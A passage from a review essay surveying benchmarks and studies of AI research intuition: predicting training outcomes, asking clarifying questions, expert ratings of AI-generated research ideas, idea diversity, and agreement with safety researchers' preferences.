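On 45 harder pairs about language technology, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five specialists got 22 (48.9%), a difference of only seven pairs. Using only the answers of the best specialist on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have raised the human score to 27. The test best protected against memorised answers used unpublished ideas that researchers had spent about 100 hours each testing. The system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

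Later models do somewhat better without fine-tuning. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) gave two of them 18,438 pairs of machine-learning programs and asked which program would perform better. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking chose correctly 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always prefers the more complex program. With so many pairs, luck can't explain the models' lead over the rule, but they were still wrong on about two pairs in five.

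### ArchitectureIQ

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses newly generated datasets, so test-takers can't have memorised the answers from published papers. A program creates a small artificial dataset, for example 256 points on a curve with a random formula. The test-taker sees a description of the dataset and three recipes for training a neural network on it, then predicts which recipe will give the lowest error on new data.

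A recipe specifies the network's architecture (how its layers are arranged), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers during training) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of those adjustments. Ren and colleagues trained a network with each recipe ten times, from different random starting points. They kept a question only if the winning recipe's worst run beat each rival's best run. Every remaining question therefore has a clear answer, but the test leaves out the close comparisons that researchers often face.

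The benchmark has 500 questions. About a third vary only the architecture, a third only the optimizer, and the rest can vary both. Guessing would score 33%. Ten machine-learning researchers, who each answered 50 questions, averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%.

| Test-taker | Optimizer only | Mixed | Architecture only | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 85% | 58% | 76.4% |
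| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 81% | 61% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 77% | 38% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 58% | 52% | 60.2% |
| Best researcher | 75% | 58% | 64% | 66.0% |

The researchers' average score is a fairer comparison than the top score, because the best of ten people on 50 questions will have had some luck. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored above that average.

The models' lead comes from questions where the optimizer varies. When only the architecture varies, GPT-6 Astra is barely distinguishable from guessing and does worse than GPT-4o. The best researcher got 14 of these 22 questions right (64%), slightly more than any model, but 22 questions are too few to conclude that people judge architectures better.

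Questions about optimizers may be easier because a few rules of thumb answer many of them. For example, the optimizer Adam can move each of a network's parameters by up to roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, which is about 1 for a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps. With the same settings, the optimizer Adagrad moves each parameter only about 0.06 because its steps keep shrinking. When training is short, the recipe that moves the parameters furthest without becoming unstable tends to win.

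Ren and colleagues turned ideas like this into a decision procedure that uses no language model, and it got 78.2% of the questions right, slightly more than any model. They developed the procedure on these same questions, which gave it an advantage over the models. Even so, the result counts against Dreyfus's original argument about rules, because the written rules did better than any of the ten researchers.

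#### Guessing and knowing

A score of 76% on three-choice questions includes some lucky guesses. To estimate how many, Ren and colleagues varied the number of choices, *k*, and fitted a simple formula:

acc(*k*) = *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*

Here *a* is the share of questions on which the model knows the answer, and *k* is the number of choices. On the rest of the questions the model guesses, and is right one time in *k*. For a model that scores 76% with three choices, 0.76 = *a* + (1 − *a*)/3, which gives *a* = 0.64, so it knows the answer to about 64% of the questions and guesses another 12% correctly. With ten choices, it should score about 68%. The same calculation gives *a* = 0.49 for the best researcher and about 0.27 for the average one, so the gap between models and people looks wider once guesses are removed.

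The formula fitted the results of four models well. But it assumes that a model's answers to a question are either consistently correct or random, and a further experiment suggests that they can also be consistently wrong.

#### When only the data changes

In this experiment, Ren and colleagues looked for pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different datasets, and kept those where changing the dataset changed which recipe won. In one pair, the data were sequences of symbols in which each symbol depended only on the one before. Making the next symbol more predictable was enough to turn a losing recipe into the winner.

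Anyone who ignores the dataset will choose the same recipe both times, so they can be right at most once per pair and score at most 50%. Four models scored between 46% and 50% on 52 such pairs, and changed their answer in only 6% to 23% of them.

In a second set of 25 pairs, Claude Opus 5 chose the same recipe both times in every pair, so it never got both questions right. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, got both right in three pairs, which is about as good as random guessing, since a guesser would get both right one time in nine.

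GPT-4o made a similar mistake with the dead cat and the river crossing, where it gave the famous answer and overlooked the detail that made it wrong. In ArchitectureIQ, giving the familiar answer usually does little harm to a model's score, because pairs where the data reverses the result were rare under the strict filter, and models scored between 81% and 95% when the same recipe won on both datasets. Ren and colleagues think human researchers also understand too little about data, but they report no human scores on the reversed pairs, so nobody knows whether people would notice the change more often.

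#### Longer reasoning

More reasoning helps models in mathematics, and it should help here too if they were working the answers out. Ren and colleagues gave several models the same 50 questions at settings from little or no written reasoning to the maximum. Accuracy hardly changed beyond the first few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When models reasoned for longer, they discussed the recipes in more detail but generally made the same choice. Ten solved examples in the prompt didn't reliably help either.

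On the reversed pairs, GPT-6 Astra scored 44% at its lowest setting and 52% at its highest, a difference of only four correct answers out of 50. The models therefore seem to judge new cases quickly from experience, which the sceptics say they cannot do. They also seem unable to correct those judgements by thinking for longer.

The networks in ArchitectureIQ are tiny and train for at most about 2,000 steps, so the results may not carry over to companies' large training runs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested predictions about runs closer to those, which trained actual language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw the first 20% of two runs, with further details of each, and predicted which would finish with the lower error. When the runs differed in learning rate, the predictions were right, but simply picking whichever run was ahead also gave the right answer. On the other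 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it compared the two runs directly (72% correct) than when it forecast each run separately and the researchers compared the forecasts (54%).

### Recognition without insight

AI systems have intuition if intuition means recognition. On ArchitectureIQ, the best models did better overall than experienced people on cases that cannot have been in their training text. But the models' recognition is patchy, and they go by what usually works even when the case at hand is different.

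The tests of language models provide almost no evidence about insight. In most of them, someone else wrote the options and made sure the right answer was among them, so a model could choose reliably without being able to come up with a new option itself. SciPredict's open questions require more than a choice, but they still ask for the result of an experiment that a scientist had already designed.

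The testers also decided what counted as better, usually a lower error or a higher benchmark score. In a test called rTaste, agents forecast the results of their own experiments, but even perfect forecasts of every training run wouldn't determine which results are worth having or whether anyone should train the network.

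## Experiments on asking for missing information

Asking for missing information is the easiest form of question choice to test, because a researcher can remove a fact from a complete task and see whether the model asks for it.

### What a question is worth

Researchers measure expected information gain, mentioned earlier as a possible training reward, in bits. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which the uncertainty among *N* equally likely possibilities is log₂ *N* bits, and the information gain is the uncertainty before the answer minus the uncertainty after it.

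Suppose a ring is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, numbered one to eight, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The question "Is the number above four?" leaves four boxes whatever the answer, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The question therefore yields 1 bit, the most a yes/no question can be expected to yield.

Asking "Is it in box 1?" is riskier. A yes, which has a one in eight chance, removes all 3 bits of uncertainty. A no leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, so it removes only about 0.19. The expected gain is (1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19), or about 0.54 bits. Three questions that each halve the remaining boxes always find the ring, whereas asking about one box at a time takes more than four questions on average.

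The measure does not account for stakes, so finding out which of two boxes holds a ring scores the same as finding out which of two bottles holds poison.

### One missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested models on problems that were each missing one fact. The model had to choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task was to work out how many she had left. The model should ask how many she had at first. Other problems were logic puzzles with dozens of rules, or plans for stacking blocks when the starting arrangement was only partly known.

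The scores are out of date because the models are from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 98% of arithmetic problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words, but for only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems.

To check whether the models failed because they couldn't do the logic, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic puzzles, but had picked the right question for only 37% of them. This doesn't rule out poor logic, because the answer to a completed puzzle is either true or false, so a model could get one of several versions right by luck.

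Models of that time also rarely answered "not sure" when given that option. Three leading models did so on fewer than 5% of the planning problems, although about 42% of the problems lacked a fact.

These results don't show that AI systems lack intuition, because the task doesn't require it. A simple search program that followed chains of up to ten steps chose the right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems.

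*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to problems with up to four missing facts and to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models solved the logic puzzles when they had every fact, which supports the earlier finding that identifying what is missing is a separate difficulty. They mistook fewer than 1% of the incomplete puzzles for complete ones. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it.

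The models were worse at working out which facts they needed. No model picked exactly the right two facts in more than 40% of puzzles, or exactly the right three in more than 20%. When the models could ask one question at a time, a poor first question did little harm as long as the second was relevant, but the models often stopped asking too soon.

### Battleship with questions

In QuestBench, the model picks a question from a list. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adapted the board game Battleship so that players had to make up their own questions. A player called the Captain tries to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid, with at most 40 shots and 15 yes/no questions. A partner, the Spotter, sees the whole board and answers the questions. Forty-two people recruited online played 126 games in pairs. Three language models then played as Captain on the same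 boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

Spotters make mistakes, which lowers the value of every question. The expected information gain becomes

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − H(ε)

where *p* is the chance that the true answer is yes, ε is the chance that the Spotter gets it wrong, and H(*x*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *x*. If ε is 0, the formula gives the same values as in the example of the ring, 1 bit when *p* is 1/2 and 0.54 when *p* is 1/8. With ε at 0.1, the value Grand and colleagues used, these fall to 0.53 and 0.25.

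Left to themselves, the weaker models wasted many questions. About 18.5% of the questions from Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta, could not have told it anything new, and nor could 14.6% of those from GPT-4o. Grand and colleagues then added explicit planning:

1. The model proposes up to ten questions and translates each into a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the programs on a sample of boards that fit what the Captain has learned so far, to see how evenly each question would split them.
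3. The Captain asks the question with the highest expected gain.

This cut the share of useless questions to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. The average gain per question rose by up to 0.227 bits, which brought the best result to about 94% of the maximum.

Better questions barely improved the two models' play, raising their scores by less than 0.03. Grand and colleagues scored each game from 0 to 1, combining shot accuracy with the share of ship squares hit. The models got more information but didn't use it. When software also chose the shots and decided when to stop asking, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76. Its win rate against people, calculated by comparing separate games on the same boards, rose from 8% to 82%.

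GPT-5 scored 0.72 without help, and planning its questions or shots made no significant difference to its play. Like the human players, it asked about eight questions a game, few of them useless. The weaker models asked nearly all of the 15 allowed. On this narrow task, a leading model of 2025 was about as good as ordinary people, though people recruited online for an hour's play are a modest standard.

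Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, tested newer models on a similar game, with no human comparison. A model must identify a secret paragraph among as many as 1,024 by asking yes/no questions. It gets only as many questions as it would need if each answer ruled out exactly half of the remaining paragraphs, which is ten for the largest set. A second copy of the model sees only the secret paragraph and answers the questions. Claude Opus 5 won 28 of its 68 games, and the five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, won between 45 and 56.

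Most of Opus 5's losses came from wrong answers by the second copy, so they are weak evidence about the quality of its questions. But the models' opening questions did differ in quality. The answer was yes between 22% and 49% of the time, depending on the model, and a question with a 22% chance of a yes provides about 0.76 bits of information on average. The splits were just as uneven when the models had only eight paragraphs to read, so the length of the text can't explain them. Potash suspects that the models have a fixed idea of what a good question looks like.

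### Agents with unclear instructions

The rules of these games require the player to ask questions, but in ordinary work an agent that lacks a fact can always guess and carry on.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks. One database task was to count the "quick" pit stops in a set of motor races, with no definition of "quick". The agents had a tool for asking a simulated person questions. Within three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks when given all the details and 39% when it had to ask for the missing ones. The 39% was still the best result of the four models. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, asked about only 14% of the gaps and completed 5% of the tasks.

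The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an agent fails if it misses a single gap. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of asking about each gap, it would ask about all four gaps in a typical task only about 14% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

The best evidence on current models comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built its tasks from 100 real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, can ask a simulated client unlimited questions, and then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test in 67% of the jobs, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 5 and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra may have scored higher partly because it helped construct the tasks and tests.

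Two smaller models also did the jobs without asking anything, and again with the full requirements in hand:

| Model | No questions | Its own questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

By asking questions, the agents therefore recovered between half and two thirds of the performance they had lost to the missing information. Their instructions told them to clarify critical details, so the test measures how well they ask when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted.

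Medical models have had similar trouble. A survey, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that they often miss key evidence, ask questions that reveal little and settle on a diagnosis too early. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) notes that on MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. However, Huang and colleagues found that a fairly small model could get 60% to 70% of the MediQ cases right from the incomplete notes alone, so accuracy on MediQ is a poor measure of how well a model asks questions.

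A more structured approach seems to help. The agent in *MedClarify* (2026) lists candidate diagnoses, then asks questions meant to reduce uncertainty about which is correct. It made about 48% fewer errors on incomplete cases than a model that answered immediately, though some of the gain probably came from having more information. The order of the questions can matter too. For example, a doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing the next examination. When Huang and colleagues tested models on pathways like this, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even if the model eventually collected every fact.

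### Inability or habit

A model might fail to ask because it can't work out what is missing, or because its training has made it answer straight away. The second is plausible because a reward based only on the final answer is the same for a lucky guess as for a correct answer reached by asking the right question.

If habit is the cause, models should be able to produce the missing questions when prompted for them. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming requests that left out necessary details. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions it needed to ask, and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. When repeatedly prompted to list possible questions, the models produced most of the needed ones within about four rounds.

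But the lists also contained many useless questions, and a long enough list will include most of the good ones. Fang and colleagues therefore had the model write programs for two plausible answers to each question, and dropped the question if the programs behaved the same. With this and other filters, and a limit of five questions per task, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the needed questions, and about half of its questions were useful. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better with more time to reason.

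Training can also change how often models ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. The trained assistant in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on about 86% of vague instructions, and in 84% of cases it chose correctly between asking and answering.

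The questions a model learns to ask depend on what is rewarded. Absolute Zero rewarded a model's questions for their difficulty, whereas *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a reward for the information that the answers supply. That reward alone produced useful questions but too few of them. A bonus for asking when a request was ambiguous produced more questions but less useful ones, and the small models in the study needed both rewards.

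Reinforcement learning can teach a model to stop asking questions too early. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out what a speaker was referring to. A model trained on example dialogues asked the right number of questions in 67% of cases that called for three, compared with 34% for a model trained with one reinforcement-learning method. In one run of another reinforcement-learning method, the model ended up answering after a single question in 84% of cases that called for two or three.

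Habit doesn't explain everything. In one version of their test, Huang and colleagues told the models how many facts were missing and required them to name exactly that many. A model that was merely reluctant to ask should have done well, but accuracy improved only modestly. This seems to show a real weakness in working out which of several connected facts matter, at least in models up to GPT-5. The failure to ask at all still looks mostly like a habit that developers can train away.

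Software can make up for that weakness when it can generate the possibilities, as it did with the boards in Battleship. But a client's request for a new booking system doesn't come with a list of everything the client might have meant, so an agent has to think of possible meanings before it can ask about them.

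## Expert ratings of research ideas written by AI

A test of insight has to let the model come up with its own idea. Nobody can look up whether a new research idea is good, so researchers usually ask specialists to rate ideas without telling them who wrote each one.

### Blind ratings in 2024

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of this kind. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one idea each. To keep later testing cheap, they limited all the ideas to better ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or false statements.

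An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote ideas on the same topics:

1. It searched for up to 120 papers on a topic and ranked them by relevance.
2. It generated 4,000 short ideas, with ten of the best papers in the prompt each time.
3. Software removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200 ideas.
4. The model compared these in pairs over five rounds, and the ideas with the most wins went to the reviewers.

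Another program rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts could then tell AI proposals from human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews and scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up in three statistical tests. The overall scores were almost equal, at 4.85 and 4.68. When Si chose the best of the agent's ideas by hand, the overall score rose to 5.34. The model may therefore have been better at writing ideas than at choosing between them. When it judged ideas, it agreed with the reviewers on which were good only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

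The human ideas were not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent's ideas were therefore compared with fairly ordinary ones, though from people who publish in the field.

Novelty scores also depend on what a reviewer has read. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. People borrow too, so the figure is hard to interpret without a similar check of human proposals. But a reviewer who isn't looking for the source of an idea could easily give a borrowed one a high score.

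### The same ideas after the experiments

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study, 19 written by humans and 24 by the agent. The researchers chose topics they knew and were each randomly assigned an idea without learning who had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it, and 58 reviewers then scored the results blind.

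| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings on all four measures. They ended up slightly lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

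The main reason seems to be that reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed the method would work. Once results were available, reviewers could see that some methods did hardly better than a simple prompt. They also noticed problems they had mostly overlooked in the proposals, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with earlier methods.

A smaller reason is that the agent tended to propose expensive studies. One idea called for native speakers of many languages to judge a model's answers, a plan that had excited a reviewer. The researcher who carried it out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Researchers made this change to six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving out those six did not change the main result.

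Luck probably contributed to the fall as well. Before the experiments, reviewers had given the 24 AI ideas an average of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. If the extra half point was luck, the score would have tended to fall by about that much anyway. It fell by 1.9, so most of the fall needs another explanation.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because the methods had not changed. Harsher reviewing is an unlikely explanation, since the human ideas kept theirs. Reviewers seem to give an idea some credit for originality when it sounds promising, then withdraw it when the idea disappoints.

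The agent's typical idea in 2024 seemed new to specialists but did not turn out especially well, which is weak evidence of insight. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far out of date, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the fall.

### Scientists rating ideas from their own papers

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers more fields and more models. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Most were in biology and medicine, and the rest were in chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, some background and the authors' own hypothesis.

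One puzzle was why borrowers repay loans more reliably when a whole group is liable for each member's debt. The human hypothesis was that members watch and pressure each other. Twenty-six models received the puzzles and the background, but not the human hypotheses, and proposed their own.

Each author then received five AI hypotheses for their own paper, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it. Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists and 6,749 took part, of whom 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable ratings. The response rate was low, but respondents did not differ noticeably from the other invited scientists in age, output, citations or earlier use of AI.

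The scientists did not rate any human hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether the AI hypotheses were better or worse than what people would have proposed. The reviewers in *IdeaTaste* (2026), by contrast, judged AI proposals mixed with recent papers.

#### Raters and familiar ideas

Bao and colleagues used embeddings to measure how close each AI hypothesis was to the author's own. An embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

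When a hypothesis was 0.1 closer to the author's own, the author rated it about 0.3 points less novel and 0.3 points more probable. The author was also slightly more willing to adopt it than expected from those ratings. Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own. However, these scientists had already done the research, so those whose results supported their hypothesis had good reason to think a similar one was likely to be true.

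Probability influenced willingness to adopt an idea more than twice as much as novelty did. The 2024 reviewers seem to have had different priorities, because their overall scores closely followed novelty and excitement and had almost no relation to feasibility. They were scoring proposals as if for a conference, and perhaps people become more cautious when they imagine doing the work themselves. Either way, how impressive an AI system looks can depend on which question the raters answer.

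Senior scientists were less willing than others to adopt the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate the hypotheses lower in quality. Social scientists gave the lowest quality ratings. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in fields where experts disagree about the basic theories, which fits Collins's expectation that machines will do best where experts agree.

#### Missing null hypotheses

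A null hypothesis is the claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. For the loan puzzle, a null hypothesis might be that joint liability itself has no effect and the people who join groups are simply more reliable. Scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses in their papers, and every model did so even less often.

Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Scientists seldom publish null results, and much of what they know about failed approaches stays in notebooks and conversations. Their explanation resembles Collins's argument about tacit knowledge.

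A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for "publishable" hypotheses, which discouraged null hypotheses because null results are notoriously hard to publish. Any current model can write "A has no effect on B" if asked. As with clarifying questions, models may leave out null hypotheses mostly out of habit, but a model that proposes one only when asked won't help a scientist who hasn't thought of it.

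Bao and colleagues also looked at 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with a null claim had been rising for years, but it fell after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The timing is consistent with AI discouraging null claims, but it doesn't establish the cause.

### How similar are AI-written ideas?

A user can ask a model for thousands of ideas in the hope that one is brilliant, but this works only if the ideas differ. About 19 in 20 of the 2024 agent's short ideas were near-copies of others.

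Bao and colleagues found the same problem mainly in models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. For each puzzle, these models' hypotheses were more alike than those of any other group. The reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider range of hypotheses. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether that range was narrower than the human one, so the claim in the paper's title that AI can't "diverge" fits the non-reasoning models much better. Even the study's reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, are from before 2026.

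*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended requests. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. That seems very high, given that answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2 on the same measure.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that this is the wrong baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a style. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, one answer might compare it to a river and another to a thief who steals hours. Such pairs have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even though their ideas are different. The lowest figures in *Artificial Hivemind* are therefore close to what different ideas would produce, and only the higher ones suggest that models converge.

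Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. They think training on people's preferences pushes models towards consensus. But some of their tasks involved interpreting evidence, and models might agree on those because one interpretation is best.

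Newer models may be becoming more distinct from one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu (2026) compared texts from 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Asking several models would therefore probably give more variety than asking one model repeatedly, although the models' answers still tended to express similar ideas in different words.

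#### The kinds of ideas models propose

Two ideas can be about different subjects but take the same approach, such as combining two existing methods. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied these approaches in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They collected 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science and, for each one, identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and AI ideas into categories.

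12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. 5% of the human ideas relied mainly on combining or unifying existing approaches, compared with 23% to 39% of the AI ideas. The human ideas were more often to explain or measure something, or to build a new tool.

Chen and colleagues also measured the total difference between the human and AI distributions:

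TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|

Here *P*(*c*) is the share of human ideas in category *c*, *Q*(*c*) is the share of a model's ideas in that category, and the sum is over all categories. The result is the share of the model's ideas that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. When ideas were categorized by the reason given for doing the research, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to people, with a value of 0.35.

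GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's individual ideas about as specific as the human ones and slightly less formulaic. The narrowness appears only across many ideas, so a reviewer who sees one proposal at a time would miss it.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though. The models had instructions to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which encouraged them to connect those papers. The human authors had no such instructions, and their ideas had survived months of research and peer review. Prompting the models for an unexplained result or a new instrument might produce a different mix.

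*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes another method, which deliberately searches for coherent research directions that scientists are unlikely to think of. Human reviewers gave ten of these ideas and ten from Claude the same average score for overall quality, 4.025 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but these reviewers did not mark the method's ideas down for being unusual.

### Training a model on the ratings

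Bao and colleagues also tried to use the scientists' ratings to build a quick way to score research directions, which developers lack. They trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, to predict which one the scientist preferred. A model trained to score text this way is called a reward model.

The training used the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two scores into a probability:

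P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the model's scores for the two hypotheses. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the model to give the scientist's preferred hypothesis the higher score, by a wider margin when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

On new pairs in biology, the reward model predicted the scientists' preferences correctly 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. The figures for social science were 64%, 67% and 62%. Bao and colleagues compare these figures with how often two reviewers at scientific conferences agreed on which of two papers was better, which was 61% of the time. But those reviewers judged complete papers, often in computer science, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward model judges hypotheses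 better than a scientist would.

The gain over untrained models also depends on how those models are prompted. When OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research rated hypotheses one at a time, it gave most of them middling scores and correctly predicted novelty preferences only 43% of the time. When it had to choose between two hypotheses, it was right 61% of the time. Bao and colleagues warn that rewording the question can change such direct choices.

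Still, AI can evidently learn part of scientists' taste from examples. A developer could use the reward model to train another model to propose hypotheses that scientists would rate as novel. But judging by the execution study, many of those hypotheses might only sound good. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a similar problem in HindSight, a test that checked ideas against their later impact. AI judges tended to overvalue ideas that sounded novel but led to little.

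Specialized software for scoring novelty hasn't solved this either. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes one such system whose scores had a correlation of 0.384 with expert ratings of 93 ideas, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 Mini, a general-purpose model, reached 0.385.

Average ratings are also a poor way to find the rare idea that would best demonstrate insight. The 2024 study could detect a difference between two groups of 49 ideas even though its reviewers often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If one of the agent's ideas had been exceptional, the reviewers could easily have missed it.

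## Do models prefer the research directions that researchers prefer?

Ratings of single ideas are noisy, partly because people can praise an idea without wanting to work on it. Another way to test a model's research taste is to check whether it makes the same choices as researchers. Those choices come from asking researchers which of two projects they prefer, or from the work they decided to do and published.

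### Choosing between AI safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of this kind for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question asked what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail in real use.
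2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Each proposal got scores from four of them.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

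Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the two best models on ArchitectureIQ, so skill at predicting training runs evidently doesn't bring agreement with safety researchers. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance and the ranking of the other models means little.

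Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the answers 77% of the time. For each proposal, they randomly chose one of two researchers who had not discussed it with the person the answer came from, and used that researcher's score. They counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. The two scores could come from different people, who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement, so the researchers' lead over the models doesn't depend on this method.

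Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, fewer than the nine expected from guessing. This is probably because models favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, even though they were given the researchers' rubric, with its instruction not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

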